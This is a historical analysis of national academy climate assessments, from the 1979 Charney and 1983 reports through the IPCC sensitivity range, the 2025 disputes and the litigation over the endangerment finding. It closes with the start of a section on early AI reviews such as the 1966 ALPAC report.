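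The most persuasive evidence for the defence is that in the spring of 1980, before the committee existed and while Carter was president, Schelling's panel had already advised learning before acting. Revelle and Woodwell were members of that panel, so Nierenberg did not need to impose the view on them three years later. This history also gives some support to the other side, because economists did shape the academy's advice. They treated warming as one of many changes that a richer world would have time to deal with, and that view entered through Schelling in 1980, when the board chose an economist to lead the first study of the social effects.

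The reply by Nierenberg and colleagues is wrong on one point. Schelling had assumed that the changes would come after the lifetimes of the people making decisions in 1983. Oreskes and her co-authors wrote that the physical scientists disagreed. Nierenberg and colleagues could find no basis for this, but the report itself contains one. Smagorinsky wrote that the climate could reasonably be expected to change significantly within the lifetimes of a large share of the people then alive, and he cited an estimate that 40 per cent of them would still be living 50 years later. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Schelling was referring to decision-makers and Smagorinsky to everyone then alive. A senator aged 60 in 1983 would probably not be alive in 2033, while a ten-year-old probably would. But a reader who cared about the children of 1983 would have found more urgency in Smagorinsky's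 chapter than in Schelling's.

Nierenberg and colleagues could not find the exact draft that went to the reviewers, or the committee's response to them, so nobody can trace which criticisms changed the text. It is also unclear whether every member fully supported the synthesis. William Nierenberg wrote in the preface that all of them "could wholeheartedly and responsibly endorse" it. Perry agreed in 2007 and added that he would never have let the report go forward over an explicit objection, but he had helped to run the study and was recalling events of 24 years earlier. Still, no member is known to have objected at the time, and several were eminent enough to do so without much risk.

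Most of the evidence suggests that there was no consensus for action for the report to contradict, though the question is still open. The JASON, Charney and Schelling groups did not propose limits on fossil fuels. MacDonald and Woodwell did oppose the synthetic fuels programme, but as individuals. Scientists increasingly agreed that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and the 1983 committee agreed with them. However, the committee settled its position on policy before it had finished the chapters that supported it. In March 1982, a year before the drafts were complete, Machta worried that Schelling's chapter would raise more questions in Congress than it settled. The minutes record that he was reassured to hear that it would make no recommendations, and that the group agreed that talk of limiting emissions was premature.

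Oreskes and Conway repeated their case for a wider public in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which several historians discussed in *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (Hamblin, Weart and colleagues, 2011). Spencer Weart, a historian of climate science, thought the executive summary of the 1983 report was biased, with important political consequences. He conceded that Oreskes and Conway could not prove that Nierenberg had deliberately distorted the conclusions, but he thought a reader could well hold Nierenberg responsible for softening them. He based this partly on an acid rain report that Nierenberg had worked on in the same year. Weart wrote that documents do show Nierenberg took part in changing that report's summary after the Reagan administration asked for a less urgent tone. This makes the charge more plausible, but it is weak evidence about how the climate committee reached its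 conclusions, because the climate report had a different author for its synthesis and the committee had already agreed on patience.

### The same range, different advice

The estimate of climate sensitivity hardly changed between Suomi's warning in 1979 and the academy's more patient advice in 1983. But from 1980 the academy also had to say when carbon dioxide would double, who would suffer and what anyone could do, so the board brought in economists, a farming expert and an ecologist. Their answers shaped the advice but were much less certain than the physics, because Nordhaus had to guess at the world economy of 2070 and Schelling at how people would live in it.

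By late 1983 the synthetic fuels programme that had prompted the study was dead. It had been the nearest thing to a decision that the academy could have influenced.

A report by the Environmental Protection Agency shows how loosely forecasts and advice were connected. *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?* was published two days before *Changing Climate*. Its analysts, Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes, expected more carbon dioxide at every date and a somewhat higher sensitivity than *Changing Climate* did. They forecast 2°C of warming by about 2040, more than 5°C by 2100, and a rise in sea level of between 48 and 380 centimetres. Yet they also advised more research and preparation for a warmer climate. They found only one effective measure, a ban on coal and shale oil from 2000, which would reduce the warming by 2100 from 5°C to 3.5°C. They judged the ban economically and politically impossible.

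Smagorinsky accused the agency of being "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". The Reagan administration also disliked the agency's report and cited *Changing Climate* as evidence that the agency's forecasts were overblown.

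## Why did the 1.5–4.5°C range last four decades, and did it deserve to?

By 1983 two academy committees had re-examined Charney's range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C and kept it. In 1988 two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which recruits scientists to assess climate research for governments every five to eight years. The IPCC adopted the range in its first report in 1990 and was still using it in its fifth in 2013. It dropped the range in 2021, a year after Sherwood, Webb and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence in one calculation and found a much narrower range, in *An assessment of Earth’s climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (2020).

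| Assessment | Warming for doubled CO2 | Best estimate | Probability attached to the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney's group, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C | "Probable error", strictly an even chance |
| Smagorinsky's panel, 1982 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C | None added |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | None | "Likely", 66–90% |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3°C | "Likely", more than 66% |
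| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | None | "Likely", at least 66% |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–3.9°C | About 3°C | 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C | "Likely", at least 66% (90% for 2–5°C) |

The same range can express different degrees of confidence. If Charney's group meant that the true value had an even chance of falling within 1.5–4.5°C, and the errors follow a bell curve, then keeping the range while raising its probability to 66 per cent shrinks the implied spread by about 30 per cent. The chance of more than 4.5°C falls from one in four to about one in six. On that reading, scientists became considerably more confident between 1979 and 2013. Sherwood and colleagues hold that the 1979 group did not try to quantify the probability, in which case nobody can tell from the ranges how much the field had learned.

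### The charge of anchoring

*Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and colleagues, 1998) examines how the 1.5–4.5°C range lasted through two decades in which climate science changed dramatically. It compares successive assessments with the research behind them and looks for ways scientists had fitted new ideas to the old figures.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues used "anchoring" to mean more than the psychological habit of staying too close to the first number one hears. They argued that climate sensitivity was useful because its imprecision let climate modellers, other scientists and officials use the same range while tacitly meaning different things by it. A modeller might take 1.5–4.5°C as the spread of results from different models, while a civil servant might take it as the limits of what could happen. In their account, an "implicit social contract"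 kept these groups from raising the differences.

The IPCC's 1990 report shows how the range survived new evidence. The simulations it covered gave results from 1.9°C to 5.2°C, and most were close to 4°C. Some recent studies with more detailed clouds gave results in the lower half of that spread. The report concluded that the models did not justify changing the accepted range, and it lowered the best estimate to 2.5°C. It thus kept a range produced by two models in 1979, although a range drawn only from the new results, which came from some twenty models, would have been higher at both ends.

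The meaning of climate sensitivity changed as well. In *Boundary Objects*, a chapter on how the IPCC influences policy, Lahn retraces the argument of van der Sluijs and colleagues. Modellers first doubled carbon dioxide because it was a convenient way to compare models. When they had to explain their results to governments, the spread between models became shorthand for how much the world would warm. Bert Bolin, who had sat in Charney's group and by then chaired the IPCC, presented the range as a key message to the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention, in Berlin in 1995. From then on, policymakers treated sensitivity as a measurable property of the planet, and their interest gave scientists a new reason to measure it.

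This argument is persuasive about how people used the range, but it does not show that the range was wrong. A range can stay the same because nobody dares to change it, or because new evidence keeps supporting it. Telling the two apart would require estimates from people who were not trying to agree.

*Climate change and the Precautionary Principle* (van der Sluijs and Turkenburg, 2006) collected several estimates of climate sensitivity available by the mid-2000s. One team varied the uncertain settings of a British climate model and got a 5–95 per cent range of 2.4–5.4°C. Another used the same approach and found values as high as 11.5°C. A comparison of eight studies put the 95th percentile between about 5°C and 9°C. The IPCC's 2001 forecasts of warming by 2100 used seven models with sensitivities of 1.7–4.2°C, which did not cover the IPCC's full range of 1.5–4.5°C.

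Studies independent of the consensus roughly agreed with its lower limit but gave higher upper limits. This supports the charge of anchoring, at least for the top of the range. But most of these studies relied on one type of evidence, and leaving out other consistent evidence makes an estimate too wide. Later work that used all the evidence put the top of the range below 4.5°C. The 2001 consensus was therefore closer to the later answer than many of its competitors, though the scientists who reached it could not have demonstrated this at the time.

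### The physics that held

In their 2011 retrospective, Bony and colleagues attribute the Charney report's durability to its physical reasoning and compare its numbers with those the IPCC and others had reached some thirty years later. The table shows how much each feedback lowers λ, in watts per square metre per degree.

| Quantity | Charney's group, 1979 | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Heating from doubled CO2 (watts per square metre) | 4, within 25% | 3.7 ± 0.3 |
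| Water vapour feedback | 2.0 | 1.8 ± 0.18 |
| Snow and ice feedback | 0.3 | 0.26 ± 0.08 |
| Clouds and related changes | 0 ± 0.5 | 0.15 ± 0.46 |

(The later value for clouds includes the effect of changes in how fast the air cools with height.)

The estimates for heating, water vapour and ice had barely changed since 1979, and their uncertainty was much smaller. Researchers had also tested the reasoning behind them. Together, this strongly supports the middle of the range. But the uncertainty about clouds was almost exactly as large as in 1979, and Bony and colleagues admit that there had been little progress in reducing it.

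That number alone is enough to explain the width of the range. With a heating of 3.7 watts per square metre, a sensitivity of 3°C requires the Earth to shed about 1.23 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Adding or subtracting 0.46 gives sensitivities of about 2.2°C and 4.8°C. Uncertainty about clouds would have produced a range roughly as wide as Charney's in any year between 1979 and 2011, even without an anchor.

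Still, it is odd that a guess about clouds made in a week matched the spread of results three decades later. Bony and colleagues could not work out how the group arrived at 0 ± 0.5, but they thought a wish to stay consistent with the large computer models may have played a part. If so, the estimate relied on those models from the start, and part of its later agreement with models is less impressive than it looks.

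The range did change before 2020. In 2007 the IPCC raised the lower limit to 2°C, and in 2013 it returned the limit to 1.5°C and gave no best estimate because different kinds of evidence disagreed. Surface temperatures had risen slowly for more than a decade, and some calculations from the temperature record were giving low sensitivities, but Pidcock (2015), in *Climate sensitivity is unlikely to be less than 2C, say scientists*, reported one that used temperatures up to 2011 and found 2.5°C. The changes count against the idea that the IPCC was unwilling to alter the range, although when it wanted a lower limit below 2°C, it chose Charney's.

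### How the range narrowed

Bony and Bjorn Stevens, a co-author of the retrospective, later led an international research programme on clouds and climate sensitivity. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *The newest IPCC report*, a key achievement of the 2021 assessment goes back to a workshop that the programme ran at Ringberg Castle in Germany in 2015. After the workshop, twenty-five scientists worked for four years on the question that Charney's group of nine had considered in a five-day meeting and some further consultation. They used three kinds of evidence.

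For the evidence about processes, Sherwood and colleagues extended Charney's hand calculation, estimating each feedback separately and adding them up. They assessed six kinds of cloud change, such as the rise of high clouds and the thinning of low clouds over tropical seas, where Charney's group had made one allowance for all clouds. They used satellite observations and detailed models of small areas, and avoided taking a feedback's strength from global models unless they could check it against other evidence.

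They also used the warming since the nineteenth century. If F is the heating from all causes so far, N the energy still accumulating, mostly in the sea, and ΔT the warming to date, then

λ = (F − N) / ΔT

and dividing the heating from doubled carbon dioxide by λ gives the sensitivity. This looks like the most direct method, but it has a trap. The oceans have warmed unevenly, and some of the regions that have warmed least lie under low clouds that reflect a lot of sunlight. As a result the planet has probably been shedding more energy per degree than it will later, when those regions catch up. Sherwood and colleagues put the difference at about 0.5 watts per degree, on the evidence of six model experiments. If the record suggests a λ of 1.8, the corrected value is 1.3, and with 4 watts of heating the sensitivity rises from 2.2°C to 3.1°C. So the slow warming that had helped to pull the IPCC's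 lower limit down in 2013 was compatible with a sensitivity of 3°C or more.

Past climates supplied the third kind of evidence. During the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the air held less carbon dioxide and large ice sheets reflected more sunlight. Scientists can estimate how much heating was lost and how much the planet cooled as a result. A sensitivity above 4.5°C would have made the ice age colder than the evidence indicates, and Sherwood and colleagues considered this the strongest argument against high values. They also used two warm periods, about 3 million and 56 million years ago.

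They combined the evidence using Bayesian statistics. They began with a deliberately vague distribution for the feedbacks, called a prior, and then gave more weight to the sensitivities that best predicted the evidence. A sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three kinds of evidence, so it could be true only if all three were misleading in the same direction. The 66 per cent range was 2.6–3.9°C. They then changed their assumptions to see how much the result depended on them.

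| Calculation | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Allowing for more extreme errors in the evidence | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.2–4.9°C |
| Leaving out the process evidence | 2.4–4.1°C | 2.0–5.2°C |
| Starting with equal odds on every sensitivity | 2.8–4.5°C | 2.4–5.7°C |
| Equal odds, and no process evidence | 2.8–5.2°C | 2.3–6.9°C |

The bottom of the 66 per cent range stays between 2.4°C and 2.8°C in every test they ran, while the top varies from 3.9°C to 5.2°C. They considered the last row too extreme to be plausible, because it discards most of what physicists know about the climate, and gave 2.3–4.5°C as the plausible limits of the 66 per cent range. The upper limit is the same as Charney's, but this time it comes from a set of tests.

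The method's weak point is its assumption that the three kinds of evidence are independent. If they shared an error, multiplying them together would make the range too narrow. Sherwood and colleagues used global climate models to interpret all three, and warned that a mistake in doing so could reinforce itself. They tested for this by removing each kind of evidence in turn, which keeps an error shared by two kinds from being counted twice. This widened the range only moderately in the main calculation, but the test would not eliminate the effect of an error common to all three.

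They also used a slightly different definition, an "effective" sensitivity that modellers extrapolate from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, instead of the warming once the climate has fully settled. The practical difference is small. On a definition close to Charney's, their 66 per cent range becomes 2.6–4.1°C.

The middle and top of Charney's range have held up well. Its lower limit should have been dropped sooner, although the evidence that eventually led to that change, especially the correction for uneven warming, was not well understood in 2013.

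### The disputes of 2025

James Hansen, whose model gave the high results in 1979, now thinks the narrowed range is too low. He had earlier told the website Bits of Science that sensitivity in Charney's sense was 3°C ± 0.5°C. In *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), he and his colleagues raised it to 4.8°C ± 1.2°C, and in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025) they gave 4.5°C ± 0.5°C, which does not overlap with his earlier range.

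One reason for the change is that Hansen and colleagues think the world was about 7°C colder in the last ice age than before industrialization, whereas Sherwood and colleagues assumed about 5°C. If the heating was the same, a calculation that gives a climate sensitivity of 4.8°C for a 7°C cooling gives only 3.4°C for a 5°C cooling. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the temperature 20,000 years ago, which geologists infer from chemical traces in sediment and shells.

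The other reason is air pollution. Sulphate particles from burning fuel reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, so they have hidden some of the warming from greenhouse gases. In 2020 new rules cut the sulphur in ships' fuel. Hansen and colleagues attribute much of the recent jump in temperature to the loss of those particles, and infer that particles had been hiding more warming than the IPCC assumed. Suppose the world has warmed by 1.5°C and is gaining 1 watt per square metre. If the net heating so far is 3 watts, the formula above gives a sensitivity of 3°C. If particles have cancelled another half a watt, leaving 2.5 watts, it gives 4°C. Estimates of the particles' effect differ by more than half a watt, so the temperature record alone can neither confirm nor refute Hansen's inference.

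The main reply is that a high sensitivity has to fit all the evidence at once. In the main 2020 calculation by Sherwood and colleagues, 4.5°C lies between the 83rd and 95th percentiles, which makes it unlikely, though they could not rule out even higher values. Reaching Hansen's figure requires accepting his estimates of a colder ice age and stronger cooling from particles, along with cloud feedbacks near the upper end of current estimates.

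The same formula is a problem for people who think sensitivity is low, such as the independent researcher Nic Lewis, whose estimates are often below those of other specialists. A reply to him on the website Skeptical Science points out that the Earth has warmed by about 1.5°C and has recently been gaining more than 1 watt per square metre, although the heating has not yet reached the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide. A sensitivity of 2°C means a λ of 2, so the heating would have to be 2 × 1.5 + 1, or 4 watts, which is a full doubling. A lower sensitivity would need more. The argument is weaker if part of the recent warmth is a natural fluctuation. With 1.3°C of lasting warming, a sensitivity of 1.75°C would need almost exactly 4 watts, which is still more than the world has had.

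Satellites have strengthened this kind of argument by tracking changes in the sunlight the Earth reflects and the heat it emits. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (2025), Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared two decades of these measurements with climate models. The planet is gaining energy faster, mostly because it reflects less sunlight, and models with low sensitivity, especially those below 2.5°C, failed to reproduce the trends. The result is tentative because two decades is a short record, cleaner air also makes the planet reflect less, and a model with low sensitivity may fail because it is wrong about something else. On balance, the satellite work supports the lower bound of the 2021 range but does little to distinguish between 3°C and 4.5°C.

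### What the number did for its users

A single range let people who could not read each other's papers work on the same problem. Economists could use it in their calculations, modellers could test their results against it and ministers could quote it. Lahn argues that it helped lead governments to define dangerous climate change as a rise in global temperature, and so to the 2°C limit that the European Union adopted in 1996 and the UN climate convention in 2010. Bony and colleagues defend the focus on one global figure because, they argue, most kinds of damage grow faster than that figure does.

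The range was less helpful about timing, because it describes the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC also estimates the transient response, which is the warming at the moment when steadily rising carbon dioxide reaches double its starting level. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity* gives the IPCC's 2013 likely range for this as 1–2.5°C, compared with 1.5–4.5°C for the eventual warming. A minister planning sea walls or power stations for 2050 needed the transient estimate.

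The range also obscured the worst cases. Its "likely" label leaves up to one chance in three that the true value lies outside 1.5–4.5°C, but people quoted the limits far more often than the label. Van der Sluijs and Turkenburg argue that a group seeking consensus tends to play down whatever it cannot agree on, often by calling it improbable, even when nobody knows the probability. According to *Scientific Consensus-Seeking*, a chapter on the IPCC's methods, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2007 about the panel's figures for sea-level rise. Van der Sluijs and colleagues (2010) added that hiding scientific dissent had helped to politicise climate science and had hindered open political debate in the Netherlands. The claim about the Netherlands is hard to test because we cannot observe how the Dutch debate would have gone without the IPCC.

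Sherwood and colleagues cite an estimate that halving the uncertainty in climate sensitivity would be worth $10 trillion if governments responded in the best possible way. The IPCC halved the width of its range in 2021, from 3°C to 1.5°C, but even in theory the effect on policy is not obvious. Freeman, Groom and colleagues, in *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness to act*, calculate that a policymaker who took the two latest IPCC reports at face value would have become less willing to act, because the narrower range reduces the risk of very high warming. A policymaker who had doubted the 2013 report and treated the new one as further evidence might become more willing.

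So the useful part of the range depends on who is using it. Romero-Wilcock and Wieners (2026), in *Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity*, simulate governments that plan for the expected sensitivity and governments that plan for the 99th percentile. The 2021 report gives the first group the 3°C figure they need, but the second group still has to go beyond the published range, which stops at the 95th percentile.

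## Can a government set an academy's assessment aside?

An American president can ignore the National Academy of Sciences, which has to answer the government's questions but cannot make it act on the answers. Ignoring a report is harder for a regulatory agency, because anyone who sues the agency can cite the report in court. Two administrations that did not want to limit carbon dioxide have faced this difficulty. George W. Bush's White House asked for a review in 2001, and his officials relied on the doubts in it for years. In 2025 Donald Trump's administration commissioned a review from scientists it had picked, and the academies then published their own without a government request.

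### Twenty-six days in 2001

Bush had made his main decisions before he consulted the academy. In March 2001 he withdrew support for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries (State Department, International Information Programs, 2001). On 29 March he told reporters that he had decided against mandatory caps on carbon dioxide because the country was in an energy crisis (AIP, *Global Climate Change*, 2001).

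Two of his advisers wrote to the academy on 11 May to ask where the science was most and least certain, and whether the IPCC's reports differed in substance from their summaries. The National Research Council's *Climate Change Science* (2001) reprints their letter. The White House wanted the answer by early June, before international talks. Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, agreed and paid for the study from the academy's own funds.

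The committee had eleven members and fourteen detailed questions to answer, which the academy had worked out with the administration. It held a conference call in early May, so the members may have started before the formal letter arrived. They met for two days in Irvine, California, and the academy released the report on 6 June, 26 days after the date on the letter. Ralph Cicerone, an atmospheric chemist, chaired the committee. The members included James Hansen; Richard Lindzen of MIT, who was well known for doubting that the warming would be large; and Robert Dickinson, who had been in Charney's group.

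The academy named the reviewers, which it had not done in 1979. The thirteen included Syukuro Manabe, William Nordhaus and a retired General Motors executive. Richard Goody, another of Charney's nine, helped oversee the review. But Alberts conceded in the foreword that the schedule had forced some compromises. The report had few references and largely gave the committee members' own judgement.

The National Research Council committee opened its summary with "Greenhouse gases are accumulating in Earth's atmosphere as a result of human activities" and stated that this was raising temperatures. The committee thought the changes of recent decades were "likely mostly due to human activities", but it could not rule out that natural variability explained a significant part of them. It kept the existing range for climate sensitivity. It estimated that water vapour and melting ice together multiply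 the direct warming by 2.5, which raises Hansen's figure of 1.2°C for carbon dioxide alone to 3°C.

The committee generally agreed with the IPCC's scientific report. It found that the IPCC's summary for policymakers put less emphasis on the reasons for uncertainty than the full report did, but that the scientists who led the chapters had consented to every change. These findings gave the White House little support for any claim that officials had distorted the science.

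### What the Bush administration did with the report

In *Remarks on Global Climate Change*, delivered in the Rose Garden on 11 June, Bush (2001) accepted that the world had warmed by 0.6°C in a century and that greenhouse gases had increased largely because of human activity. He then listed what the academy's report showed was unknown, including how much natural fluctuations had contributed to the warming, how far and how fast the climate would change, and what level of warming was dangerous.

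Each item had some basis in the report. The committee had written, for example, that no one could name a safe level of greenhouse gases without a value judgement about acceptable risk. But Bush left out that the committee had cited simulations in which the world warmed by 1.4–5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, and had warned that global warming could well do serious harm by the end of the century. The wide range reflects uncertainty, but even its lowest value is more than twice the warming that Bush had just accepted.

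Bush again rejected the Kyoto treaty and announced new programmes of climate research and technology. The academy's review had not changed the decisions he made in March. Cicerone believed that it had more effect in Congress. According to Illinois ECE's *Alumnus leads White House-requested climate-change study*, he said that some leaders there had become more convinced and that more action would probably have followed but for the attacks of 11 September. Nobody can test that claim, and Cicerone was assessing his own committee's work.

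The hedge about natural variability was more useful to the administration than the main finding. In September 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused a petition to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles. Among its reasons, it cited a line in the body of the 2001 report that a causal link between rising greenhouse gases and rising temperatures "cannot be unequivocally established".

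White House officials also edited the government's own climate documents. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science* found that at least 181 changes to one research plan played up uncertainty and at least 113 more played down the human role. Philip Cooney, chief of staff at the Council on Environmental Quality and a former lawyer at the oil industry's main trade association, made most of the changes. He testified that he had relied on the academy's major findings.

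That defence fits some of the changes, because the 2001 committee had stressed uncertainty, but it does not fit all of them. Cooney changed a statement that warming "will" affect Arctic land to say that it "may", although the academy's committee had reported that models predicted the most warming at high latitudes. In 2006 another official at the council edited the draft testimony of Thomas Karl, a member of the 2001 committee, to describe the climate as "affected" rather than "dominated" by human influences. The House committee approved its findings on a party-line vote, as AIP (2007) reported, and it did not accuse the administration of trying to control the research itself. Readers can still judge the edits from the quoted drafts.

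### Two academy reports in the Supreme Court

States and private groups took EPA's refusal to court. In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to regulate any air pollutant from new vehicles that its administrator judges to contribute to pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger health or welfare. The majority rejected EPA's arguments that greenhouse gases were not pollutants under the act and that regulating them would be unwise even if they were.

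On the second, the justices held that EPA could decline to regulate only if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or gave a reasonable explanation for not deciding. If the science was too uncertain for a judgement, EPA had to say so. Some remaining doubt about the cause of past warming was not enough, so the line EPA had relied on from the 2001 report did not justify its refusal to regulate.

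Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote for the majority, also cited the Charney report in his history of the subject. He called the council's 1979 response "unequivocal" and quoted the warning about a wait-and-see policy, but that warning came from Verner Suomi's foreword, not from Charney's group. Stevens also wrote that the 2001 committee had drawn heavily on the IPCC's 1995 report, although it had mainly reviewed the 2001 report. Neither error affected the result, because the case depended on what the act required of EPA.

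In 2009 EPA made the judgement that the court had demanded, concluding in its endangerment finding that six greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions and for much other climate regulation. In 2010 the academies dropped their earlier hedge and stated, in a study that Congress had requested, that human activities largely caused climate change, according to the National Academies' retrospective.

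### Two rival reviews in 2025

In July 2025 EPA proposed to withdraw the finding, and the Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all known for doubting mainstream estimates of the danger. They were not outsiders to the field, and the academy had thanked Christy and other scientists in 2001 for advice on how the IPCC worked.

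The National Academies responded to EPA's proposal with *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare*, released on 17 September 2025. No department had asked for the report, and the academy paid for it from two of its own funds, one of them an endowment named after Ralph and Carol Cicerone.

| | Academy, 2001 | Energy Department, 2025 | National Academies, 2025 |
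|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The White House | The energy secretary | The academies themselves |
| Who paid | The academy | The department | Two academy funds |
| Members | Eleven, appointed through the NRC | Five, chosen by the secretary | Unpaid experts chosen by the academies |
| Climate sensitivity | In line with earlier estimates | Likely lower limit of about 1.8°C, not 2.5°C | Not one of its five main conclusions |
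| Main finding | Warming real and probably mostly human | Warming less damaging than people commonly believe | Evidence of harm stronger than in 2009 |

This dispute was hardly about Charney's question of how much doubled carbon dioxide would warm the world. The department's report accepted the IPCC's upper limit of 4°C and disputed only the lower one. Even a sensitivity of 1.8°C would mean appreciable warming, and Charney's group had been confident of no more than that. The legal test is whether the gases endanger people, which depends at least as much on how a given amount of warming affects health, crops and coasts as on climate sensitivity.

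According to E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*, more than 200 people and organisations answered the academies' committee's public call for evidence, supplying more than 600 peer-reviewed articles. The committee concluded that the 2009 finding "has stood the test of time, and is now reinforced by even stronger evidence".

The academies also had the stronger procedure. They appointed a committee, invited evidence from anyone and had others review the draft, while the department's five authors shared a similar outlook and worked out of public view. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, both campaigning groups, sued the department under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the same law that had threatened the academy's private deliberations in the 1990s. According to *Despite congressional threat, National Academies releases new climate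 report*, the department dissolved the group in the hope of ending the lawsuit, and did not amend or defend the group's work. That is a reason to doubt how much the department was prepared to rely on the report, though the way the group was formed does not determine whether any of its arguments is right.

### A repeal that relied on the law

EPA finalised its repeal of the 2009 endangerment finding on 12 February 2026 and abolished all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* describes the reasoning as mainly legal. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to set vehicle standards to address global climate change, and relied on Supreme Court decisions of 2022 and 2024 that had narrowed agencies' powers. It also argued that the act concerns local and regional pollution, which resembles an argument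 it made in 2003 and the Supreme Court rejected in 2007.

If a court accepts that Congress never gave EPA this power, the strength of the evidence on harm, including the academies' assessment, is irrelevant to the case. The new Supreme Court decisions gave the agency a good reason to prefer a legal argument regardless of the academies' review, and a win on the law could also stop a later administration from restoring the standards. The review may also have driven EPA away from the science, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

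Seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal on 18 February. Twenty-four states and several cities and counties joined a second challenge in March. ECNS's *U.S. states contest Environmental Protection Agency's rollback of greenhouse gas endangerment finding* (2026) reports that the challengers accuse EPA of ignoring decades of evidence, including academy findings submitted during the public comment period. Submitting them matters in practice because courts judge an agency's decision largely on the material it had at the time. If the judges reject EPA's reading of the act, the agency will have to explain why it disagreed with the academy findings.

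Some of the challengers have also asked EPA to reconsider, partly because EPA had called cuts in emissions from American vehicles futile. Ruth Clusen made much the same argument about synthetic fuels in 1979. The justices answered this argument in 2007, when they wrote that agencies usually deal with a huge problem in steps.

The appeals court in Washington has moved slowly. Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) reports that in April the court set dates only for preliminary motions, and Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) reports that by mid-August it had set no timetable for the main arguments. Both articles support the repeal and suggest the judges may be waiting for a new president. But the parties caused some of the delay by asking the court to hold off while EPA considered the request for reconsideration.

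The academies' credibility has mattered more to some people than to others. Most climate scientists already accepted what the committees of 2001 and 2025 reported, so there was little need to persuade them. In court, an academy report can be powerful evidence once a judge decides that the law makes the science relevant, as in 2007. An unwilling president can set a report aside with few consequences, but in both 2001 and 2025 the government still had to find reasons it could defend in public. It looked for them first in the doubts the academy had expressed, and later in the statute.

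### The academies' money

By paying for a study themselves, the academies avoided the risk that a department would cancel the contract, but the rest of their budget, much of which comes from federal agencies, remained exposed. In July 2026 they published a report on how far climate change contributes to particular heatwaves, storms and floods, a question that matters in lawsuits against oil companies. Republican members of Congress had already written in April to allege bias among the authors, as TAG24's *Major US science body prepares to launch climate change report* reported.

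Within days of publication, Trump accused the academies of "Climate Fraud" and told federal officials to review their conduct. PJ Media's *Axing the Climate Fraud* (2026), which supports him, dates the order to 22 July and describes it as an instruction to consider suspending or ending their funding. The officials he named decide which organisations are barred from doing business with the government, so the threat went well beyond climate research.

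Trump also complained about a chapter on climate science in a reference manual that the academies help publish for judges. In early August the academies took the chapter off their website. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reported that their presidents reaffirmed their support for climate science at the same time. *Trying to bury the science*, in The Straits Times, reported that the academies said questions about how the chapter had been prepared called for an independent review, which a spokesperson expected to finish in the autumn.

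Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, alleged that people who finance climate lawsuits had helped to pay for the manual, and that its authors had ties to the campaign behind those lawsuits. An academy should take such allegations seriously, since its reports carry weight in court partly because judges assume that the authors have no stake in the case. But the academies removed the chapter before the review, and only after the president had threatened their income. The removal will have been justified if the reviewers find undisclosed conflicts of interest. Otherwise, the academies will have to explain why they could not leave the chapter up during the review.

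## Which official reviews of artificial intelligence came before the 2020s, and what were they asked?

The National Academy of Sciences reviewed one branch of artificial intelligence, machine translation, thirteen years before Charney's group met. Three federal agencies wanted to know whether the research deserved their support. Over the next half-century other bodies reviewed AI, mostly to tell a sponsor what the research could do or how much of it to pay for. A few also considered whether machines might one day escape human control. They gave reassuring answers but published much less of their reasoning than Charney's group did.

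### Computers that translate, 1966

The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) is usually called the ALPAC report, after the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee that wrote it. The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded work on machine translation for about a decade. In October 1963 Leland Haworth, the foundation's director, asked the academy on behalf of all three for a committee to advise them. He later made the same kind of request about astronomy. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired ALPAC, and most of the other members worked on language or computing.

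The committee reasoned that an agency could justify funding such research if the field was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or if the work clearly promised to cut costs soon, improve performance or meet a practical need. Most of the projects had practical aims, so the committee applied the second test, which required it to study the demand for translation as well as the computers.

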